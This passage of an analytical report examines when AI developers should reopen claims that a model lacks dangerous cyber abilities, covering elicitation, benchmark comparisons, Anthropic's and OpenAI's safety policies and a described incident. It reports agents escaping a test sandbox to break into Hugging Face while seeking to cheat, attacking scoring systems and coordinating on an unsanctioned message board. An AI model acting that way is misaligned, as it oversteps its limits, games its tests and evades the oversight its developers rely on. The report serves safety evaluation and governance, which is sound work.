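| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

A claim that the model's horizon was below 50 hours would hold on the first estimate and fail on the other two. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the existing state of the art. It also concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. These conclusions rely partly on information from OpenAI, whose model METR was evaluating. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post, but METR did not change its conclusions as a result.

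Counting cheating as failure is a reasonable way to compare models, but it can understate what a model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Counting the shortcut as a success assumes that the model would have. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The best remedy is to close the loophole and repeat the attempt.

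For a cyber claim, the cheating may itself be evidence of the dangerous ability. If M broke into the scoring server to read the answer, counting the attempt as a failure would hide a successful attack. The developer should report such attempts separately and have a security expert judge what they show.

### False alarms and missed changes

Every threshold in the screen trades unnecessary tests against missed dangers. A false alarm about M leads to one unnecessary light test. If the developer misses a method that takes M past 5%, it may rely on a false claim until the next scheduled test, up to six months later. If the developer judges that period to be 50 times as bad as an unnecessary light test, it should test any method with more than a 1-in-50 chance of making the claim false.

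The threshold is no higher than 2x because gains from the same method vary widely between tasks, and a method that gives a 2x gain on harmless repairs could well give 4x on an intrusion. A threshold of 1.1x would send almost every published method to the testers. That would leave them less time to learn each one properly and risk the hurried elicitation that led Anthropic to abandon its three-month schedule.

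The developer can count false alarms, because each one leads to a test that finds nothing, but missed changes leave no record. To estimate how many it misses, the developer could test a random sample of the rejected methods on the intrusion. If it tested 30 in a year and none noticeably raised M's step count, it could be fairly confident that the screen was wrong about no more than about 10% of the methods it rejected. This check would not cover methods that monitoring never found.

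The threshold for reopening a claim should be lower for test faults than for new methods, because reading the logs of failed attempts takes little effort and one fault can invalidate many results. A fault that could have hidden a success should reopen the claim immediately, even if nobody knows yet whether it changed the result. A fault that could only have raised M's score can wait for the next scheduled assessment, unless the developer used the same test to estimate the margin.

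People who did not write the claim are better placed to make these decisions. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers building a safety case tend to look for evidence that their system is safe, and may choose test tasks that are less likely to reveal a dangerous ability. They recommend appointing challengers inside the company, followed by outside reviewers, to find flaws in the argument. As a precedent, they cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. M's challengers would need the logs of failed attempts and the list of rejected methods, because a summary of the scores would not show that a server was broken or that somebody dismissed a scaffold too quickly.

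## When do other models' results or incidents reopen a claim?

Sometimes M's developer learns of another model's result without learning how it was achieved. Suppose that in March another company announces that its model, N, completes the 32-step intrusion in 30% of attempts. The announcement may not describe N's scaffold, but M's developer still has to decide whether N's success casts doubt on the claim that M succeeds in under 5% of attempts.

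If N completed the task on the same copy of the network that M's assessors used, no broken server made the task impossible. But N's success doesn't show whether M could do the same. N may have succeeded because of a scaffold or a token budget that would help M just as much, in which case January's assessors may have missed an ability that M already had. Or N may have succeeded because its developer trained it on thousands of security exercises. M never had that training, and a better scaffold may not make up for it.

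### Which models are comparable?

N's result is stronger evidence about M the more the two models have in common. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out criteria for comparing models under the EU's AI Act. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and so skip some checks, such as tests by outside evaluators. The reference must either have been on the market before the code came out or have passed a full risk assessment. The developer must also know it well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three criteria for each risk:

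1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant, up-to-date light benchmarks are all equal to the reference model's or lower, within a negligible error.
3. No known difference between the models is likely to increase the risk materially. The code's examples are architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and "affordances", which include access to tools and computing power.

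Where the developer is unsure, it must leave a sufficiently wide safety margin.

These criteria are for applying a finding of safety about one model to another that is no more capable. M's developer has to decide whether to apply a finding of danger, and can reverse the criteria. If M scores at least as well as N on the same benchmarks, has the same tools, and no known difference explains N's success, M can probably do what N did. The standard can also be looser here, because wrongly treating two models as alike only leads to an unnecessary test if the developer does it in order to run one, but may miss a danger if the developer does it to avoid one. The code uses a looser term, "similar model", when it lists incidents with other models among the reasons to update a risk report. The developer need only assume from the information it has that the two models are materially alike.

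Benchmark scores are the easiest criterion to check, but they stop being useful once models score near the maximum. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest short-form cyber tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. Scores this close to perfect can't show whether one model is much better than the other at longer tasks.

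Architecture is harder to compare. The code assumes that developers know their own models well enough to do this, but for another company's model it requires all the access that a full assessment would need, including access to the weights. M's developer won't have that access to N.

The code's list of examples doesn't include training, though the list is open-ended and testing might reveal a difference in training as a difference in capabilities. Because training is the main rival explanation for N's success, M's developer should check for training differences directly, for instance by seeing whether N's documentation mentions reinforcement learning on security tasks.

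The code also requires action when a comparable model used as a safety reference no longer qualifies as safe. The developer then has six months to find another reference for each model that relied on it, or to complete the skipped assessments. That is a long time if the danger comes from a scaffold that anyone can download, because people could use it on those models in the meantime.

### Updating the odds

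The developer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far N's result should shift its confidence. Suppose that after the January assessment the developer sees a 5% chance that M has a hidden ability, so that better elicitation would take it past the claimed limit. (This 5% is the developer's doubt about the claim, not the 5% success rate in the claim.) The developer then estimates how likely a result like N's would be in each case. If M has the ability, current models can probably do the task and other teams are likely to find a way, so the developer puts the chance at 40%. If M lacks the ability, success requires something M doesn't have, and the developer puts the chance at 10%.

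Among 1,000 developers in this position, 50 would have a model with the hidden ability, and 20 of those would see a result like N's. Of the other 950, 95 would see such a result anyway. So of the 115 developers who see one, 20, or about 17%, would have a model with the hidden ability. The estimates of 40% and 10% affect this answer only through their ratio, so 4% and 1% would give the same answer.

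The ratio of 4 is a guess, and it depends on how N compares with M. The table shows the effect of other guesses, all starting from 5%.

| What the developer knows about N | Likelihood ratio | Chance that M has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Much stronger than M, with heavy training on security tasks | 1.2 | 6% |
| Similar benchmark scores, scaffold unknown | 4 | 17% |
| Older than M and weaker on every benchmark | 20 | 51% |

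The most worrying result is therefore a success by a model weaker than M, because better training can't easily explain it, whereas a success by the strongest model on the market is barely evidence about M.

If two companies report such results, the developer shouldn't simply apply the ratio of 4 twice, which would raise the chance to 46%. Both teams may have used the same public scaffold or trained on similar exercises, in which case the later result adds little evidence to the earlier one.

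Even a 5% doubt exceeds the 1-in-50 (2%) threshold the developer used for new methods. Repeating January's test would hardly reduce that doubt, but N's result gives the assessors something new to try.

### Running M in the other model's scaffold

The most informative light test runs M in N's scaffold, with the same tools and token budget. Suppose this test would reveal the ability 80% of the time if M has it, and would give a false alarm 10% of the time if M doesn't. A positive result raises the chance that M has the ability from 17% to about 63%, and the developer starts a full assessment. A negative result lowers it to about 4.5%, close to the estimate from the January assessment.

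If the developer can buy access to N, it should also run N in M's January scaffold. Suppose N averages 17 steps there and 18 in its own scaffold, while M averages about 5 in both. The difference then comes from the weights, and M's claim stands. If N instead averages only 6 steps in M's scaffold and M averages 15 in N's, the scaffold accounts for most of the difference and M's claim is in doubt.

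A scaffold may also suit only the model it was built for. N might do well only in its own scaffold because the prompts fit the way N responds, and M might do badly there for the same reason. The assessors should spend some time adapting the scaffold to M before they accept a negative result. Similarly, the EU code requires evaluators to match the scaffolds and tools they know people use with similar models, unless they can rule out similar use of their own model.

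N's company may keep its scaffold secret. M's assessors can then test only their own reconstruction, and a negative result will reassure them less.

### Mythos Preview on the 32-step network

AISI has published results of this kind for The Last Ones, the simulated network behind M's task. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the network. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the next-highest average, at 16 steps.

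Both models had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, so the budget doesn't explain the gap. More likely, Mythos Preview has better weights for this work. The developer of a model at the level of Opus 4.6 would therefore learn little from Mythos Preview's success about whether its own model has a hidden ability.

But the number of completions is weak evidence for either model. Zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, so AISI's test could not support a claim that Opus 4.6 succeeds in under 5% of attempts. The average number of steps separates the models better.

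AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a network no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be chance, but the Cooling Tower result suggests a real improvement. AISI warned that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates without any new release. The name "Mythos Preview" therefore refers to at least two sets of weights, and a developer who uses the model for comparison has to know which set produced the result.

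GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so the ability isn't peculiar to Anthropic's training. GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. If two models score alike and one looks dangerous, somebody should check whether the other is too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how some sceptics instead took the similarity as a sign that Anthropic was exaggerating.

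AISI's comparison does not show whether an older model could match Mythos Preview on real software if it had the same scaffold. A fair test would give the older model the same code, tools and budget, then leave it to find the flaws itself. Showing it only the faulty function would overstate its ability, because recognising a flaw is much easier than searching a large program for one. Web access could also overstate its ability, because the model might read a published description of the flaw.

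The simulated networks are also easier to attack than many real ones. They have no active defenders, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A real incident can provide evidence that simulations lack. In June 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol with a claim much like M's. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, Sol could find flaws and build parts of an attack but couldn't carry out a complete attack on its own. The security company Irregular found that Sol still struggled with well-defended targets.

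In July, agents running Sol and an unreleased internal model escaped a cyber test's isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. AISI had already found Sol increasingly able to sustain long simulated attacks. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that the incident implied these abilities "do apply in real-world settings".

This doesn't show that the claim about Sol was false. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the internal model carried out most of the attack. It was about the same scale as Sol, but OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other abilities. One Sol agent repeated an attack that others had worked out, then failed to extend its access. Other Sol agents copied small amounts of private data. Sol therefore carried out parts of an attack with help, while the claim was about what it could do alone.

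The words "on its own" had come to cover less of what the model might do in practice. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents shared discoveries and pooled their computing power, which took them "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board.

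One successful intrusion in the real world is compatible with M's claim about success rates if enough agents tried. At M's January rate of about 0.2% per attempt, 1,200 independent attempts would have roughly a 90% chance of at least one complete intrusion. If the agents can share notes, their attempts aren't independent and the group may do better than this calculation suggests. To decide whether an incident refutes the claim, an assessor needs to know how many attempts failed, how many tokens each attempt used and what help the successful agent had.

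M's developer should respond by stating in the claim whether copies of M may work together. It can then run a light test in which several copies share one record of their findings. OpenAI could do the same with Sol. If a group of Sol copies performs nearly as well as the internal model did, a scaffold can replace much of the internal model's special training, and Sol's claim needs a full reassessment.

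### Separating ability from behaviour

The agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on their test. Nobody had told them to attack it, so the incident was evidence about their behaviour as well as their ability. CyberScoop (2026) reported that OpenAI concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. The table separates the evidence about behaviour from the evidence about ability.

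| Finding | Evidence about ability | Evidence about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running mainly the internal model broke into a company's live systems | Strong, but for a large group sharing its work | Strong, since nobody asked for the attack |
| A Sol agent repeated another agent's attack | Sol can repeat a known attack, though it may not be able to devise one | Sol agents joined in without instructions from a person |
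| With ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt, the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold | None | Strong |
| Some agents declined to take part | None | Agents in the same situation behaved differently |

The 100-fold reduction benefits ordinary customers, but it does not support an inability claim, because an attacker will write a prompt that asks for the attack. Conversely, harmless misbehavior by a model is no reason to repeat a capability test.

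Persistence belongs partly to both categories. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning were responsible for most of the incident, and that they rarely gave up even when a task seemed impossible. A model that gives up early will look less capable than it is. M's assessors should check whether M abandoned any January attempts while it still had tokens left, and if so, repeat them with instructions to keep going.

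The incident also shows that some test failures reveal little about what a model can do elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in the cyber test, and some tasks may have had no known solution. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board. Agents that were stuck on the test were meanwhile breaking into a real company.

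### What the reviews covered

On 28 July, OpenAI promised to take its findings to its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework, which defines its High and Critical levels. That review was an opportunity to reconsider whether Sol belonged below Critical. Since 28 July, OpenAI has begun to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

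On 7 August, while the investigation was still under way, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed Sol as High, not Critical. It did not say whether that assessment considered the break-in. In a post on 26 August, OpenAI announced better isolation, more monitoring and new alignment training, but no new rating for Sol. It had also built a new evaluation of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during the cyber test. That evaluation measures behaviour, and the post reports no matching test of Sol's capabilities, alone or in a group.

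A new rating would have required deciding how to treat groups of agents. One way for a model to count as Critical is to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that autonomous agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to that definition. But the definition refers to "a model" and doesn't specify how many copies may cooperate. It is also unclear how much Sol contributed to an attack that the internal model led.

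The purpose of the outside review was instead to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

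METR has called for much deeper access in future investigations, including the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). A capability retest would need the same access. OpenAI had by then encrypted the internal model and withdrawn it from research use. This was a sensible way to contain it, but nobody can compare the model with Sol unless OpenAI allows tests under strict controls.

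### Near misses and old records

OpenAI had reasons to reconsider its claims before the Hugging Face break-in. The EU code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. An alert on 27 June led responders to a cyber test whose agents were misusing an internal service, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of that service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

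The discovery of 5 July was evidence of ability as well as a security problem, because the agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in real software. One of the models involved was an internal model of about the same scale as Sol. If near misses with a comparable model reopened a claim, Sol would have needed another look soon after its launch. Such a rule works only if the security team shares its findings with the people who maintain capability claims. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July response didn't know the significance of the communication between agents, although another team had seen some of it in May.

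Axios reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Such a breach can be evidence that a model is able to attack a real organisation, depending on how well that organisation was defended.

An incident at one company gives others a reason to search the records of their own past evaluations. When M's developer hears of a break-in elsewhere, it can start by searching the logs of the January assessment for attempts in which M left the simulated network or attacked the scoring system. If it finds one, M may already have shown an ability that its score of zero did not reflect.

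## What have developers promised and done?

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to test their models again after a fixed increase in effective compute, 4x at Anthropic and 2x at OpenAI. Neither company's main safety policy now contains such a number. Anthropic instead publishes a report on the risks of its released models every three to six months. OpenAI tests a model before release, or when it makes a significant change to how people can use it. A released model with no further changes would therefore be discussed regularly under Anthropic's policy, and perhaps never under OpenAI's.

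### The two policies side by side

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, from April 2025. The table shows what would make each company look at a model again.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | Not stated | Not stated |
| Passage of time | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | "Periodic" deeper tests, interval not stated |
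| New elicitation methods | Not stated | Monitor them and reassess evaluations "as needed" |
| Results from other companies' models | Not stated as a reason to test | Not stated as a reason to test |
| Incidents | Not stated as a reason to test | Review the safeguards if they seem to be failing |
| Released models covered | All of them, in each Risk Report | Only after an update or a significant change in conditions of use |
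| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company, reviews test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Otherwise, senior managers at both companies make the final decision on whether an old claim still holds.

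### When OpenAI looks at a model again

OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not already covered by its safeguards. This includes every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent that represents a substantial advance, even if only employees will use it. It also includes small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. If OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk while still in development, it also chooses a checkpoint to test during training.

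OpenAI's framework can also cover unchanged weights, if OpenAI changes the conditions of use so much that its existing report on the model no longer reasonably applies. The framework's examples are allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant features. Under this rule, M's developer would have to reassess M before letting customers fine-tune it, because the January assessment assumed that they couldn't.

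This rule is useful, but it covers only changes that the company itself makes, so it doesn't apply if an outside team publishes a scaffold that doubles M's step count. For such cases OpenAI promises to monitor elicitation techniques and to "reassess our evaluations as needed". This could mean retesting old models, or only improving the tests for the next one. OpenAI sets no deadline and doesn't specify how large an improvement has to be to trigger a reassessment. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides, so the group could order a new test of M but doesn't have to.

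OpenAI divides its tests into two kinds, much like the light test and the full assessment. Every covered model first goes through automated "scalable evaluations". For each evaluation, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, has not, or needs a "deep dive", which can include red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations.

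OpenAI explained in 2025 that it was releasing models more often because advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities without as much training. Automated tests can keep up with frequent releases, and occasional deep dives check that the tests still work. The same advances make training compute a poor trigger for reassessment, so dropping the 2x rule was understandable. But OpenAI replaced it with a test at each release, and because a model is released only once, the new rule does not trigger a second test of the same model.

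The two-stage process also depends on how well staff run the automated tests. If no score reaches its warning level, the group may recommend no further action. Suppose M's warning level is an average of 7 steps. M averages 4.5 steps with January's scaffold, so nobody orders a deep dive, but it would average 10 or 11 with February's better scaffold. OpenAI guards against this by requiring the best scaffolds available at the time, the most capable settings, and a version of the model that rarely refuses. These requirements are demanding, but they reflect the state of elicitation on the day of the test.

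A footnote covers models that OpenAI makes from another model by fine-tuning, compression or distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). If the original was below the High threshold, the new model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think its capabilities have increased significantly. This rule is sensible for compression, which seldom makes a model more capable, but riskier for fine-tuning, which can make a model much more capable at a narrow task. A version of M fine-tuned on security exercises should always count as an exception.

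OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its safeguards if another company releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. If company N released such a model, M's developer could use a rule like this to argue that M adds little to the danger. The framework has no matching rule that makes N's success a reason to check whether M can do the same.

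### OpenAI's rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had concluded the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The Hugging Face break-in and the discovery that Astra might be at the Critical level prompted the decision. OpenAI said outside organisations would take part in the revision.

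In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no models with Critical capabilities and expected to update its framework before it had one. It also promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, it was still using the 2025 framework, and it described the necessary safeguards in the same announcement. The framework defined the danger, but OpenAI had to work out much of the response while the model was already in development.

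The announcement of the rewrite also revealed that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on the internal model that led the break-in. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, The Next Web reports. A developer that wrongly thinks a model can't do something has less reason to watch for it, and so is less likely to collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. Monitoring rules that depend on a capability claim should therefore include some models that the developer believes are safely below the threshold.

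The Next Web adds that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July, a month before the announcement, and described this as streamlining. The framework relies on people to monitor new methods and decide when a test is out of date. Unless OpenAI assigns that work to others, a promise to reassess "as needed" will have little effect.

### Anthropic's change from tests to reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It required a comprehensive assessment of a model after a 4x increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in elicitation. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic has revised it four times since.

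Anthropic had begun to remove numbers from its policy well before that. In October 2024, when it extended the interval from three months to six, it also dropped a rule that testers should use 1% of the training compute for elicitation. Testers now had to match the effort an attacker would be likely to make. Anthropic also stopped asking its board to approve specific tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. Staff instead had to use the best evidence available at the time to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic explained that new research can make specific methods outdated.

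Anthropic's current policy replaces the comprehensive assessment with a Risk Report. Each report has a coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication, and covers every model publicly available on that date. It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use, if those models could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. For each model, Anthropic promises to describe the evaluations, their results, and the safeguards in place. It then estimates the remaining risk, discusses whether any of its thresholds have been crossed, and explains whether the benefits justify the risk.

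Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis if it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model analysed so far.

Neither rule applies to an older model that a better scaffold makes more capable. M would have to overtake the strongest model Anthropic had analysed, and even then the rules cover releasing a model or using it internally, not changes in what outsiders can do with it. An updated analysis of M would normally come in the next Risk Report. The August 2026 report had a coverage date of 15 July and came out on 14 August, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. A scaffold published on 16 July could therefore go without a published analysis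 for seven months. If elicitation improved by 16x a year, M's margin would run out before then.

The old rule required a new assessment. The current policy requires Anthropic to report each model's evaluations but doesn't state how recent they must be. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together and to justify each grouping. It could comply by restating M's January result and explaining why it still applies, without testing M again. That might be enough if staff had checked for new methods and found none that mattered, but without that check the report would make an old result look current.

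The policy also has no capability threshold for M's kind of danger, cyberattacks by users. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic does test its models' cyber abilities, and it reported that those of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were the strongest of any models it had released. But Anthropic would have to include a claim like M's in a Risk Report only if it chose to include cyberattacks among its threat models. OpenAI's framework does cover cybersecurity, with High and Critical capability levels.

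The next table applies both policies to a series of events after M's January assessment. It assumes that Anthropic has chosen to include cyberattacks.

| Event | Under Anthropic's policy | Under OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|
| February: outsiders publish a scaffold worth 4.9x | Nothing until the next Risk Report | Reassess evaluations if OpenAI thinks it necessary |
| March: model N completes the intrusion | Nothing until the next Risk Report | No new test of M required |
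| May: the developer lets customers fine-tune M | Extra analysis only if the result is significantly more capable than every model already analysed | New assessment if January's no longer reasonably applies |
| July: six months have passed | M must have appeared in a Risk Report | No new test of M required |
| September: tokens cost a tenth as much | Nothing until the next Risk Report | The Safety Advisory Group decides whether conditions of use have changed enough |

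OpenAI's rule is better for May because it considers the change in M's circumstances. Anthropic's is better for July because it at least requires someone to write about M again. Neither company has to run a test after the February scaffold or model N's success, although either development could overturn the claim about M.

### What Anthropic gained and gave up

The six-month rule could have required a company with several available models to do many full assessments a year. With Risk Reports, Anthropic writes two to four documents a year and can concentrate on the models that matter most. A Risk Report also covers capabilities, safeguards and likely attackers together. This is useful for M, because a rise in its success rate from 4% to 6% matters more if anyone can download the weights than if the developer can detect and block attackers.

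In these reports, Anthropic also has to describe how its safeguards have changed since the previous report. If it began using a model internally between reports, it has to say whether the decision to do so still looks reasonable in light of new information. Anthropic could usefully reassess old capability claims in the same way.

The main loss is a rule that outsiders could check. Nobody outside Anthropic can prove that it should have treated a model as "significantly more capable", because the policy doesn't define the term. The loss is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic measured effective compute by its own method, so outsiders couldn't easily have checked a 4x increase either. The six-month deadline was much easier to verify, and something like it survives in the publication schedule, but the testing itself no longer has a deadline.

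Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy was that the old version would have required it to pause after a test found a danger until its safeguards were adequate, whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful developer can no longer do research on the most capable models. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still commits to delaying development in some circumstances, for instance if it has a highly capable model, a significant lead, and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

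This is an argument for changing the consequences of a test, not for testing less often, since a company that may continue despite a danger has even more need to know how large it is. Anthropic's reasons for dropping fixed methods in 2024 apply more directly. If tests and elicitation change every few months, a detailed rule soon becomes outdated, and staff spend their time complying with it instead of improving the tests.

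In April 2026, the blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on for important decisions. He gave the company credit for admitting that it would not keep them, but thought the change would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. In a second post under the same title, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so its value depends on whether people trust the company. He thought the regular Risk Reports were among its most important parts.

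*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reaches a milder conclusion. GovAI values the reports for their transparency, but says they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers a company that is honest about its constraints to one that retains formal commitments but breaks them.

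The more serious objection for an old model's capability claim is thezvi's. Commercial pressure favours the newest model, which attracts customers and reviewers. Anthropic may well be sincere about safety and still write only a paragraph about M's claim when the claim needs a month of testing. A fixed rule is most useful for work that is easy to postpone, such as retesting last year's model.

Anthropic has added some outside checks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an external review of any Risk Report. A review is compulsory if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. About once a year, another organisation checks whether the company followed its own procedures. This check covers matters such as whether a report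 appeared on time, but not whether its conclusions about the model were right.

### The Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. It is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that a one-month gap between the coverage date and publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed quite long. Anthropic had introduced the coverage date only in July, explaining that a report meant to stay useful for several months needs to be thorough, and that staff can't easily add the latest developments at short notice.

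Most of the argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The section on all other models begins on page 75, and the next section begins on page 76. This brevity can be justified, because if the most capable models pose little risk, weaker models with the same safeguards should pose less. Anthropic's February report had included a list of all Claude models in an appendix.

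A new model's result can stand for an old one's only if newer models are better at every task that matters, and they aren't always. On a test of how far models can replace Anthropic's researchers, thezvi reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. The difference between the first two may be chance, but a developer should still compare scores on the task in question before relying on the new model's result. It also has to check the safeguards, since the older model's may be weaker.

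The report did revise one earlier judgement because of incidents. Within weeks of disclosing in July that its models had breached real organisations during evaluations, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty following recent disclosures of this kind. Its published policy doesn't list incidents as a trigger for reassessment.

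This change in a risk rating concerned how models behave. It did not require anyone to remeasure what the models can do, although such breaches can also be evidence of ability.

### A threshold that moved

A classification under Anthropic's threshold for automated research can become outdated in another way. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. "Dramatically" means that two years of progress at the earlier rate happen in one.

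In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3x more compute and 3x better algorithms, or 9x in total. At double the rate, a year would bring 9², or 81x. Doubling researchers' productivity might not double the rate of progress, because they may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. If it sped up progress by only 30%, a year would bring 9¹·³, or about 17x.

Anthropic changed this definition twice within five months. The February wording could have referred either to progress or to researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. In July it decided that AI doubling the rate of progress doesn't meet the threshold if this only offsets a slowdown in other sources of progress, because the overall trend might then continue at its old pace. For example, a year without AI assistance might bring only 3x, and AI assistance might restore the old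 rate of 9x. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

A model assessed in March could therefore be classified differently in August, even with the same weights, user methods and test results. The developer might only need to compare the old evidence with the new definition, without running a new test. If M's developer lowered its limit from 5% to 3%, it would likewise have to check whether it made enough attempts in January to support the stricter claim. Zero successes in 50 attempts would not be enough to support either limit. Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, so earlier conclusions about that danger need the same check.

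The companies' thresholds differ too. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is for a new generation of models to take a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, for several months in a row. If research were running at three times its old speed, Anthropic might declare its threshold met while OpenAI's was still far from met. A statement that a model is "below the threshold" in one company's policy therefore doesn't show that it is below the threshold in another's.

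### Was the threshold already crossed?

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier threshold in the same area, the ability to automate entry-level AI research. It said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. If Anthropic turned out to be wrong about what the model could not do, it would still have a separate argument for safety.

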